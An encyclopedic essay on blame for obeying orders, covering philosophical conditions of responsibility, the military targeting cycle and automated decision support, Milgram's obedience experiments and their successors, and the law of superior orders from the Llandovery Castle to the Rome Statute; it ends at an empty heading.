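# Moral responsibility for following orders: nuclear launch crews, drone operators and automated targeting

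## When a person who obeys is responsible for the result

Moral responsibility for following orders is a problem in ethics and military law about when people deserve blame for the results of carrying out someone else's decision. Soldiers are the standard case because an army works through a chain of command, the ranks through which an order passes from the person who gives it to those who carry it out. The operator is the person at the end of the chain whose action releases or guides a weapon, such as a missile officer turning a key or a drone pilot. The commander who authorises the weapon's use is usually somewhere else, and software may have helped choose the target.

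Placing all the responsibility on whoever gave the order, or all of it on whoever fired, is hard to justify, because a commander may have acted on a junior analyst's mistaken report, and an operator may have had no way of telling that the order was a bad one. It therefore helps to start with what must be true of anyone before blame makes sense.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew, in some sense, what she was doing. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) uses the running example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. To be directly blameworthy for the broken arm, John seems to need awareness of four things: what he is doing (starting a treadmill with a person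 on it, as opposed to switching on a light), what makes it wrong, what may follow, and something else he could do instead.

The conditions for moral responsibility are hard to apply to people under orders. An operator who mistakes a clinic for a weapons store knows that she is firing a missile but not that she is hitting a clinic. Philosophers disagree about how precisely she must foresee the consequences. Some require a belief about the specific kind of harm that occurred. Others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt, a standard that almost everyone who handles a weapon meets. The condition that a person must have alternatives is even harder to apply. Neil Levy holds that a person is blameworthy only if she believed she had alternatives, which would excuse a soldier who sincerely thought refusal was impossible. Carolina Sartorio disagrees, holding that someone who believed she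 had no choice can still be to blame if that belief did not interfere with her deliberation. On Sartorio's view, an order does not excuse an executioner who was eager to carry it out, even if he believed he could not refuse.

On most views, a person can be blamed for causing harm without strictly knowing that the act would cause it. In an example of Gideon Rosen's, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman believed it was arsenic but had no good grounds for thinking so. He therefore did not know it was arsenic, yet he is as guilty as if he had known.

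Each of the usual excuses concerns one of the two conditions. Ignorance concerns knowledge. As Alvarez and Littlejohn point out in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, if you did not know about the arsenic in the sugar, you have an excuse for putting it in the tea. Duress concerns control. In law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Excuse*, it arises when someone threatens a person with death or other serious harm unless he commits a particular crime, and legal systems differ over whether to accept it at all. An order amounts to duress only if the penalty for disobeying is serious enough, as a firing squad would be and a lost promotion would not. Incapacity is a more radical excuse, because a person who is insane, or whom somebody has heavily drugged without his consent, cannot choose in the way that blame presupposes.

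### Ignorance that is a person's own fault

If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But suppose his employer had given him a booklet about the equipment, he had thrown it away unread, and there was a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers would then call his ignorance culpable and say that it does not excuse him, or not completely. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act", something a person does or fails to do that leaves him ignorant later. John is to blame for the injury because his ignorance resulted from throwing away the booklet.

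Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and others argue that throwing away the booklet is an act like any other, so John is to blame for it only if he knew at the time that he ought to read it. If he did not, they look for a still earlier lapse, and so on until they find a moment when he knowingly did wrong. Often there is no such moment, so they accept that a great many people who do harm in ignorance are blameless. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, calls this view volitionism and contrasts it with attributionism, which holds that ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern.

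Several replies described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fit military life rather well. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who does something without being sure it is permissible can be to blame, even if the uncertainty was blameless, because uncertainty about harming others is a reason to hold back. William FitzPatrick thinks a person is to blame if his ignorance came from vices such as laziness, arrogance or incuriosity, provided that he could reasonably have done better. Levy objects that someone who does not see his incuriosity as a vice has no reason, from his own point of view, to correct it.

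The regress probably matters less for soldiers than for John, because armies write the duty to check into their manuals. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a Pentagon manual that contains a warning, in bold type, about the possible consequences of failing to exercise due diligence in developing targets. An analyst trained on that manual can hardly plead that it never occurred to him to check, though he can plead that he had no time.

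### Excuses, justifications and answering for harm

People plead obedience as both a justification and an excuse. According to Duff's *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, a justified act is, roughly, of a kind that people normally have good reason to avoid, but something in the circumstances cancelled or outweighed that reason. An excused act went against the balance of reasons, but it would be unfair to condemn the person for it. A soldier who maintains that it was right to do as he was told offers a justification. If he concedes that the act was wrong but says he could not have known, he offers an excuse. Someone who pleads insanity offers neither, because he denies that he was a responsible agent, and some theorists therefore call insanity an exemption.

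Bruno, in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, doubts that wrongdoing and fault can be separated so cleanly. He argues that ignorance, duress and compulsion can affect whether an act was permissible, as well as who was at fault for it. Duff accepts a similar point about accidents, that a person who knocks over a vase he could not have known was there has done no wrong. If everyone above an operator misled her, it is therefore an open question whether she did wrong without being at fault or did no wrong.

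Someone has to answer for the dead, but having to answer for a death is different from deserving blame for it. Duff points out that whoever breaks your vase owes you an explanation even if he was not at fault, and a good explanation spares him the blame. Criminal law mostly puts the burden on the prosecutor instead. Under the English law of criminal damage, the person who broke the vase has nothing to answer for in court until a prosecutor proves that he broke it intentionally or recklessly. So a person may deserve blame without having committed a crime.

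Commanders must answer for more than their subordinates do. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes a navy relieving a ship's captain of command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep in her cabin. Filler holds that a commander who delegates carrying out a task, whether to subordinates or to a machine, remains responsible for it. This seems right if responsibility means having to answer for the result, but whether the captain also deserves blame depends on things like how she trained the crew.

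### The steps of a strike

To apply any of this to a modern air strike, one has to know who does what. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the American procedure as a cycle of six phases, which may overlap, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage. According to *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, a brief for legislators by the watchdog group POGO, the procedure is meant to ensure that commanders have proper oversight and that each decision is backed by enough intelligence and legal advice.

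Intelligence analysts first study how an adversary's forces, fuel supply or communications work, identify the things whose loss would hurt the adversary, and open an electronic folder on each. A promising building goes on a list of candidate targets. It becomes a valid target only if its function bears on the commander's objectives and attacking it would comply with the law of war. The command also keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Targeting*, striking anything on that list requires national-level approval.

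Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, checking again whether the building is what the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve this optional step for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or of mixed civilian and military use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. A board then validates candidate targets by checking them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers, called judge advocates, also review targets for legal compliance, but they only advise the commander, who makes the decision.

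Specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The estimate informs that judgement, but the Joint Chiefs rule out deciding by numbers alone. The most sensitive cases go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The commander approves, rejects or amends the list of targets, and staff turn it into orders for particular units. The unit plans its mission and confirms the target's identity before the operator releases the weapon.

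That is the procedure when there is time. When a target turns up during the day's operations, people run through similar steps much faster, and the approval process can be very short if one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon. In those cases the operator may know more about the target than anyone above her and have only minutes to use that knowledge.

Several of these points involve rules of engagement, the standing orders that set when, against whom and with what approval soldiers may use force. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a handbook chapter for American military lawyers, describes them as commanders' tools for regulating force. The basic American set dates from 2005, and commanders add rules for a region or an operation. These may name the officer who can approve a certain class of target, or restrict a type of bomb. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law of war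 but never looser, so the U.S. Air Force expects that anyone who follows them will stay within the law.

This gives an operator reason to trust an order that fits the rules. But she has to know which rules apply, and in Afghanistan, American and NATO rules were in force in the same area. She also can't learn from the rules whether the building on her screen is still what the folder describes.

### In, on and out of the loop

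Where software does some of this work, officials tend to describe the human role in terms of a loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes the usual definitions from Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, a weapon may select targets but attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. By this definition, a decision-support system keeps a human in the loop, because the software finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves approval to a person.

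DiNapoli, a lawyer in the U.S. Army, wants the Pentagon to drop terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop." One of his objections is that which term applies depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car in front. The terms also set no minimum standard for human judgment. An officer who studies a recommendation for an hour is in the loop, and so is one who clicks "approve" after two seconds, even though responsibility depends partly on what each of them knows. DiNapoli would replace the terms with a standard of meaningful human control, which is control informed and effective enough to make people responsible for what a weapon does.

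Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that there is also no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Meanwhile, human review is under pressure to shrink towards two seconds. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported fears at a hearing in Washington that people won't be able to keep up. Filler worries that commanders under such conditions may come to use a machine's output as moral insulation, so that a strike feels technically authorised and nobody feels that he chose it. Logs of every click would help a later inquiry, but, as he notes, a record of how a system reached its output is only evidence, and a person must still answer for the strike.

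### A strike on the wrong building

In an invented case, a militia kept rockets in a building at the edge of a town. The militia left in the winter, and in the spring a charity moved its clinic there. The targeting database still lists the building as a weapons store, and the no-strike list still has the clinic at its old address. An analyst updates the target folder, a lawyer reviews it, and a commander approves it in a batch with thirty others. At ten in the morning, an operator destroys the building, killing eleven people.

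The analyst did not know about the clinic, but he could have learned of it from a newer satellite picture in the archive, which showed a queue at the door. His failure to open that picture looks like a benighting act. A volitionist would ask whether it occurred to him that he ought to look, while FitzPatrick would ask whether he failed to look out of laziness or overconfidence. If his superiors allowed him only four minutes per folder, however, he could not reasonably have done much better, and the question becomes whether the people who set that limit are responsible.

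The lawyer read a description of a weapons store, which is a lawful target. Her legal reasoning was sound, but she could have asked how old the picture was. She had no power to forbid the strike, but if she had objected, the commander would have had to either wait or overrule her knowing her reasons.

The commander could have stopped the attack, and he probably knew less about this building than anyone else involved. Vetting was optional under doctrine, and he did not ask for it. He has to answer for the deaths whatever the inquiry finds, but how much blame he deserves depends on whether he had good reason to trust thirty-one folders in one sitting.

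The operator's responsibility depends on what she could see. If she fired at coordinates from a hundred miles away, she had nothing to go on beyond the order, and her ignorance is about as innocent as ignorance gets in war. Suppose instead that she had a camera and watched the building for ten minutes. She saw a woman carry a child inside, reported it, was told that the target was valid, and fired. She doubted that the strike was permissible, which on Guerrero's view can be enough for blame. She was also not under duress, since she would have faced a reprimand or perhaps a hearing for holding her fire. Still, she had to weigh her doubt against the approval of three people whom she had every reason to think better informed.

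The lawyer and the commander were no better informed, because both had relied on the analyst's folder. The operator saw three checks, but all of them rested on the same outdated fact. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a part and it is hard to blame any of them for the whole. If software had compiled the folder, some would speak of a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no human can fairly be blamed. Filler thinks that any such gap comes from institutional choice, deliberate or negligent, and this case illustrates his point, since somebody chose the four minutes.

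Real cases are messier than this one and their records are worse, but the same three questions apply. What did the person know, counting what she could and should have found out? What could she have refused to do, and with what consequences? Whose decision fixed the outcome, leaving little for the others to decide by the time they acted?

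## Milgram's obedience experiments and later studies of acting under orders

Records of real strikes seldom show what an operator knew or what would have happened if she had refused, but in a laboratory the experimenter controls both. Stanley Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes the most famous experiments on obedience, which he ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. An authority told ordinary people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, and Milgram recorded when they refused. They faced no punishment or material loss for refusing, so none of them could plead duress.

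### Milgram's procedure

In Milgram's experiments, each volunteer arrived for what he understood to be a study of memory. A rigged draw made him the "teacher" and an actor the "learner." The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and seated the teacher at a generator with thirty switches labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and was told to give him a shock for each mistake, moving up one switch each time.

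There were no real shocks. In the standard version, the learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded at 150 to be let out, and was screaming by 285. After 330 volts he fell silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four prompts, ranging from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on" (Russell, 2024, *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*).

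Milgram asked a group of psychiatrists to predict the result, and they expected about one person in a thousand to reach the last switch. In the version where the teacher could hear the learner through the wall, 25 of 40 teachers reached it.

The teachers who were ordered to give shocks do not seem to have wanted to hurt the learner. In a control experiment, Milgram let 40 teachers choose any shock they liked for each mistake. Their average choice was between the third and fourth of the thirty switches, and 38 never went beyond the point at which the learner first protested vehemently. The order accounts for most of the difference between the shocks these teachers chose and those given by teachers under orders.

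### Distance and divided labour

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results, and the versions that bear most closely on weapons and chains of command are these:

| What happened in this version | Participants | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room pounds on the wall but has no voice | 40 | 26 (65%) |
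| Learner in another room protests aloud | 40 | 25 (62.5%) |
| Learner sits in the same room | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Experimenter goes away and leaves a telephone number | 40 | 9 (22.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| A fellow teacher presses the switches while the participant reads out the word pairs | 40 | 37 (92.5%) |
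| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |

Obedience fell as the victim came closer. In the version with the shock plate, the learner refused to put his hand on it from 150 volts onwards, and the experimenter told the teacher to force the hand down. Milgram suggests several reasons why distance might matter. A teacher who only hears the learner knows that he is in pain without feeling much about it, as a bombardier knows what his bombs do. It is also easier to avoid thinking about someone you can't see, and easier to hurt someone who can't see you. When the lever is in one room and the cry comes from another, the two don't feel like parts of a single act. Cameras complicate this for modern weapons, because an operator may see the face of a person thousands of miles away.

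By contrast, people obeyed less when the authority was farther away. When the experimenter left the room, most people stopped before the end, although 15 of 40 continued to the end in a similar version where he left recorded instructions.

Obedience was highest when somebody else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 people carried on with their part. This version is the closest to the position of an analyst who prepares a target folder or a lawyer who reviews it. But these participants were doing less than the other teachers, and some may have thought, perhaps correctly, that the shocks would continue without them. The result therefore does not show that people will do the same thing more readily once someone has divided it up.

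Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, and Milgram did not plan them as a systematic set. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the end. They coded fourteen features and found that eight had a reliable effect, including how close the victim was, how far away the experimenter was, how indirect the participant's role was and whether peers refused. Moving the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in nearby Bridgeport made no reliable difference, and neither did the participant's sex. Even with pooling, no statistical method can separate the effect of the indirect role from anything else peculiar to the version in which a peer pressed the switch, because there was only one such version.

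Milgram left the version of his experiment with friends and relatives out of his book, though he privately called it a powerful demonstration of disobedience. Russell thinks he feared how his ethical critics would react, since one father had been pressured to shock his own son. For decades, readers therefore believed Milgram's participants were somewhat more obedient than his results showed.

### Repeating the experiment

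No ethics board would now approve Milgram's full procedure. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) therefore stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first protests aloud. In Milgram's experiment, 79% of the participants who went past that point continued to the end, so Burger could estimate what his own 70 adults would have done. They obeyed at only a slightly lower rate than Milgram's participants had in the 1960s.

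In Poland, Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues tested 80 people on a generator with ten buttons. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 90% pressed the last button. Three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman, but too few people refused for the researchers to draw a firm conclusion.

The same laboratory has since tried to make participants feel some responsibility for the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, point out that Milgram's "teachers" never taught the learner. In their experiment, half of the 80 participants first helped the learner study the material. Nine of those 40 refused to finish, compared with four of the 40 who only examined him. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the participants who had taught him needed significantly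 more prompting to continue.

These studies show that people today will still begin giving shocks when told to, but they provide much less evidence about how many would continue to the end of Milgram's procedure. Participants who press only ten switches do not have to decide what to do about a man who screams and then goes quiet. In the 2025 experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski also removed the cry in which the learner demands to be let out. Their 90% is therefore not comparable with Milgram's 62.5%.

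### Why people obeyed

One of Milgram's participants, whom he calls Fred Prozi, told the experimenter after 180 volts that he couldn't stand it and was not going to kill the man. He asked who would take responsibility if anything happened. The experimenter replied, "I'm responsible for anything that happens to him," and Prozi went on. At 375 volts, after the next room had gone silent, he stood up and asked the experimenter to check on the learner. The experimenter refused. Prozi asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility, was told that he did, and continued to 450 volts.

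Milgram explains such behaviour by what he calls the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes and so no longer regards himself as responsible for what he does. He may still care about doing the job well, and Milgram noticed participants reading the word pairs with great precision. But the person lets the authority decide what the job is for and whether it is right.

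Some of Milgram's own data fit his theory of the agentic state badly. He asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Those who had disobeyed assigned the most to themselves, but those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the theory, answer that people may have felt differently while they were sitting at the shock generator. That is possible, but the theory then depends on a feeling that nobody measured at the time.

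The experimenter's prompts also cast doubt on the idea that participants had become instruments of the experimenter's will. If they had, a direct order should have worked best. The first three prompts, which were requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, generally worked. Only the fourth was a plain order, and by Grzyb and Dolinski's account it always led to refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can amount to a command, and that the fourth prompt broke a promise that participants could withdraw at any time.

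Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who was lead author of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher propose instead that people obeyed because they identified with the cause. On this account, called engaged followership, the teachers saw themselves as helping science and the experimenter as its representative. They kept going as long as they identified with him more than with the learner. This would explain why appeals to the experiment worked better than an order. To test the idea, Haslam, Reicher and a colleague asked people to read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and rate how far a participant would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where the raters expected participants to identify more with the experimenter.

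Grzyb and Dolinski have several objections. In one of the versions with the most obedience, expert raters thought participants would identify more with the learner. A later experiment found just as much obedience when the researchers presented the study as a commercial marketing test, which is not a noble cause. They also argue that committed followers would not have been as distressed as the participants were. This last argument seems weak, since people are often distressed by things they do for causes they believe in.

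The experimenter also recorded interviews with participants, mostly straight after the sessions. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them and found little sign of engaged followership, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Most of the participants doubted that anyone had come to serious harm.

A simpler explanation is that people dreaded confronting the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which about 11% of people continued to the end in versions where they could stop without a clash, compared with about 55% in the others. This fits the low rate of obedience when the experimenter left the room. It also means that many participants would have faced only a few minutes of embarrassment if they had refused.

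The explanations have different moral consequences. An engaged follower thinks the experiment is worth the learner's pain, so he is offering a justification and can be blamed if it is a bad one. Someone who disapproved throughout but could not bring himself to refuse is asking to be excused. Prozi looks much more like the second, but Milgram's participants may not all have obeyed for the same reason.

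### Whether they believed in the shocks

Any teachers who saw through the deception would not have believed they were harming anyone. Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared participants' belief in the shocks with how far they went, but Milgram never published the result. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain stopped earlier, on average, than those who did not.

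Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that in an analysis of 656 questionnaires, participants who believed the shocks were real were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter as those who did not. Gina Perry, a historian of science, concludes that the experiments are better evidence of empathy and defiance than of slavish obedience.

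Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris dispute the claim that participants knew the shocks were fake. In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they report that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would have been so upset if they hadn't believed it. They return to the question in *True believers* (2024).

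Part of the disagreement is probably about who counts as a believer, since Perry and colleagues compare full believers with everyone else, a group that would include people with slight doubts. The timing of the question also matters, because Milgram asked it after telling participants that the shocks were fake, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember being suspicious. Russell, relying on Perry's earlier research, adds that about 600 participants left the laboratory thinking the shocks had been real. One of them later checked the obituaries for the learner's name. Widespread disbelief seems unlikely, though doubt probably explains some of the obedience.

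A teacher could also believe that the shocks were real but doubt that they would do serious harm. The experimenter told hesitant teachers that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage. A teacher who believed him was trusting an expert, much as an operator trusts the people who approved a target. But by the end, the learner had complained about his heart and stopped answering, which was good evidence that the experimenter was wrong. On Guerrero's view, a teacher who was only fairly sure that the shocks were harmless could still be to blame for continuing.

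### Measuring the sense of agency

Milgram learned what his participants felt mainly by asking them later. Since 2016, Emilie Caspar, a psychologist now at Ghent University, and her colleagues have used a less direct measure of participants' sense of agency, taken while they give shocks, which are real in most of these experiments. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* defines the sense of agency as the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their consequences.

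A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when their movement was voluntary than when it was involuntary. If the true delay is 500 milliseconds, a person might estimate 350 after choosing to press the key and 420 after being ordered to press it. Researchers would interpret the longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

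People who act on orders give longer estimates than people who choose freely. *Only giving orders?* found this whether or not the keypress led to a shock, which suggests that the effect comes from being under orders in general and is not a way of protecting oneself from guilt about hurting someone. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), Caspar adds that people obeying orders report feeling less responsible and show less guilt and less empathy for the victim's pain. She had tested about 800 volunteers by then, and only 27 had disobeyed her.

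In *Only giving orders?*, commanders, too, had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose and acted for themselves. This may have been because the commanders had not pressed anything, so in a second experiment, commanders gave their orders through a keyboard and judged the delay from their own keypress. Their estimates were no shorter when they gave orders than when the other person chose freely.

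Soldiers might respond to orders differently from civilians, because obedience is part of their job. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. Each participant lay in a brain scanner, watched live video of another person's hand, and heard repeated instructions to shock or not to shock it. Nobody had disobeyed in pilot studies, so the researchers told participants explicitly that they did not have to follow the instructions.

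The cadets refused harmful orders less often than the civilians. When they did refuse, their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's own actions, was weaker than that of civilians who refused. Earlier studies had found no difference in sense of agency between cadets and civilians, and one found similar patterns of brain activity in civilians and military officers. So there is little evidence that military training by itself weakens people's sense of agency when they follow orders.

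The difference in refusals may also come from how participants were paid. They earned five euro cents for every shock they gave. Civilians kept the money, but the cadets, who were not allowed to earn extra income during working hours, had to give theirs to a charity or similar organisation of their choice, so they could tell themselves that each shock was for a good cause.

Delay is another problem in applying these results to weapons. Tricoche and colleagues note that the effect of agency on time perception fades once the outcome comes more than about four seconds after the action. Many missiles take longer than that to arrive. The experiments may well describe how an operator feels when she presses the button, but they cannot measure how strongly she connects that press with an explosion half a minute later.

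### Feeling responsible and being responsible

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for acts that violate their own standards. According to Scientific American, someone who says "I was just following orders" does this by shifting the blame to whoever gave the orders. People can also blame the victim. One of Milgram's participants was disgusted with the learner for not cooperating and told him to answer and get it over with.

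Prozi did not necessarily become less to blame when the experimenter accepted responsibility. Both before and after that moment, he knew that the learner was in pain and that the learner wanted to stop, and he could have got up and left. The experimenter's assurance made it easier for Prozi to continue, and it made the experimenter more to blame.

The results for commanders also suggest that a weaker sense of agency does not make people less responsible. If it did, the person who gives an order and the person who carries it out would both be less responsible than someone who did the whole thing alone. Two people could then reduce the blame for a killing by splitting it into an order and an act. Milgram's question about shares of responsibility encourages a similar mistake, because the answers had to add up to 100%. If two people could each have prevented a harm and knew it, both may be fully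 to blame.

People can also feel more responsible than they are. A careful driver who hits a child may feel responsible for the rest of his life, although he did nothing wrong.

A psychological state could excuse someone if it removed his ability to refuse or perhaps, on Levy's view, his belief that he could refuse. The agentic state does not seem to do either. When two peers refused, 36 of 40 people stopped before the end, so most of those who would have obeyed alone were capable of stopping. People who heard that they had no other choice responded by refusing, which suggests that they did not believe it.

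Still, refusing was harder than it looks from outside. Milgram thought it unfair to judge his participants by what people say they would do, since everyone he asked expected to disobey. That is a reason to blame the participants less and to look at who made refusal so hard. An organisation that keeps the victim out of sight and gives each person only a small part of the task creates the conditions in which Milgram's participants obeyed most. If its leaders know this, they are responsible for that arrangement as well as for their orders.

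## The law of superior orders, from the lifeboats of 1918 to the boat strike of 2025

Milgram's participants risked little more than embarrassment by refusing, but a soldier can go to prison for disobeying a lawful order or for obeying a criminal one. Courts have dealt with this dilemma mainly through the defence of superior orders, the plea that an accused person is not guilty because a superior ordered the act. Most courts now reject the plea if the accused knew that the order was unlawful, or if the order was manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary sense and understanding would plainly have seen that it was illegal.

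### Firing on survivors at sea

In June 1918, a German submarine sank the Llandovery Castle, a Canadian hospital ship, and then fired on survivors in the lifeboats. The commander claimed he had thought the ship was carrying American airmen. When Germany's Imperial Court of Justice heard the case in 1921, he was out of reach, so the court tried two of his officers, who pleaded that they had followed his orders.

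*Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors*, published by the legal forum Just Security, sets out the court's reasoning. The judges agreed that a subordinate has no duty to question his superior's orders and can assume they are legal. They also accepted that many rules of international law are ambiguous and that people at war often have to decide on poor information. The court still convicted the two officers, because everybody knows that killing defenceless people in lifeboats is against the law. It allowed some mitigation, since the principal guilt lay with the commander and it is hard to refuse a military order.

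A British military court in Hamburg heard a very similar case in 1945. In March 1944, Heinz Eck's submarine had sunk the Peleus, a Greek ship on charter to the British government. On Eck's orders, his men fired a machine gun and threw grenades at the survivors in the water. Eck argued that he had to destroy the wreckage because aircraft might otherwise spot it and hunt for his submarine. His men pleaded superior orders.

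The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, conceded that no sailor carries a library of international law. He said that convicting the subordinates might have been unfair if the legality of the order had required careful study. But he thought it obvious "to the most rudimentary intelligence" that an order to kill helpless survivors was unlawful. The court sentenced Eck and two others to death, a fourth man to life imprisonment and a fifth to fifteen years.

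### Nuremberg and the threat of death

The Allies wrote a stricter rule for the trial of Germany's leaders. Under Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, following the orders of a government or a superior did not free a defendant from responsibility, though the tribunal could consider the orders in sentencing. Read literally, this rule would convict even a soldier who could not have known that his order was criminal. The problem hardly arose at Nuremberg, where the defendants were ministers, generals and party leaders.

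In 1950, a United Nations commission of lawyers restated the law of Nuremberg as a set of principles. According to Principle IV, an order does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him." Unlike the manifest illegality test, which concerns what the soldier knew, this clause concerns what he could do. A soldier may know that an order is criminal and still have no real choice if his commander will shoot him for refusing.

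In July 1995, Dražen Erdemović's unit of the Bosnian Serb army shot busloads of Muslim men and boys near Srebrenica. He said he refused at first, but his commander told him to line up with the prisoners and be shot too if he felt sorry for them. He then killed dozens of people. He later confessed to the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In October 1997, its appeal judges ruled by three votes to two that duress can reduce the sentence of a soldier who kills innocent people but cannot fully excuse him.

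The majority feared that the defence would weaken the law's protection of innocent life, and thought that soldiers, unlike civilians, accept the risk of death as part of their work. Antonio Cassese, one of the dissenting judges, replied that the prisoners would have died whatever Erdemović did, so the law required him to give up his life without saving anyone. Cassese's argument seems stronger on how much blame Erdemović deserves. The majority's reasons mostly concern which rule would best discourage such killings, and the tribunal eventually sentenced him to only five years.

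Few soldiers who plead superior orders faced anything like this. Most of them risked only a court-martial or the contempt of their comrades.

### Kafr Qasim and My Lai

In October 1956, Israeli commanders brought forward a curfew on a group of Arab villages and ordered the border police to shoot anyone outdoors after it began. Many villagers were away at work and had not heard of the change. As they came home to Kafr Qasim, policemen shot dead nearly fifty of them, including women and children.

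The policemen pleaded that they had obeyed orders, but an Israeli military court convicted several of them and the battalion commander who had passed the order down. The judges wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it, an image that Israeli soldiers still learn. Officers in neighbouring villages had received the same order and let people come home, so it was evidently possible to recognise at the time that the order was unlawful. All the convicted men were free within a few years.

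American courts applied a similar test after soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai, in South Vietnam, in 1968. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 of them. He argued that he had been obeying an order, that the army had always taught him to obey, and that he did not know the laws of war. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction, describing a soldier as "a reasoning agent" who must respond as a person, not a machine. His lawyers objected that a standard of ordinary sense was unfair to soldiers who had less than most. The court answered that even the most ignorant man in the army would have known he could not kill these people.

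Calley said that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, gave the order, but Medina denied it. A court-martial acquitted Medina (Dale Russell, *Command and Consequence*, 2026). Whatever Medina said, an unwritten order is easy to deny afterwards, and the subordinate may then have to answer for the killing alone.

### The conditions in the Rome Statute

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets three conditions drawn from this history. An order relieves the accused of responsibility only if he meets all three.

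1. He was under a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question. A volunteer who took instructions from a friend in another unit would fail here.
2. He did not know that the order was unlawful. This depends on the individual, so a military lawyer might fail it where a private would pass.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful. If it was, sincere ignorance does not help him.

Under Article 33, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available mainly for war crimes, and only for those an ordinary soldier might not recognise. Just Security's backgrounder goes slightly too far when it lists Article 33 among the texts confirming that there is no such defence.

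The treaty deals with duress separately, in Article 31. The defence requires a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm. The accused must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid that threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid. The article does not rule out duress as a defence to killing, so someone in Erdemović's position might fare better under it than he did, but he would still have to explain why dozens of deaths were not a greater harm than his own.

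The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court, but its Manual for Courts-Martial also allows the defence of superior orders unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or the order was manifestly unlawful.

### Why soldiers may presume that an order is lawful

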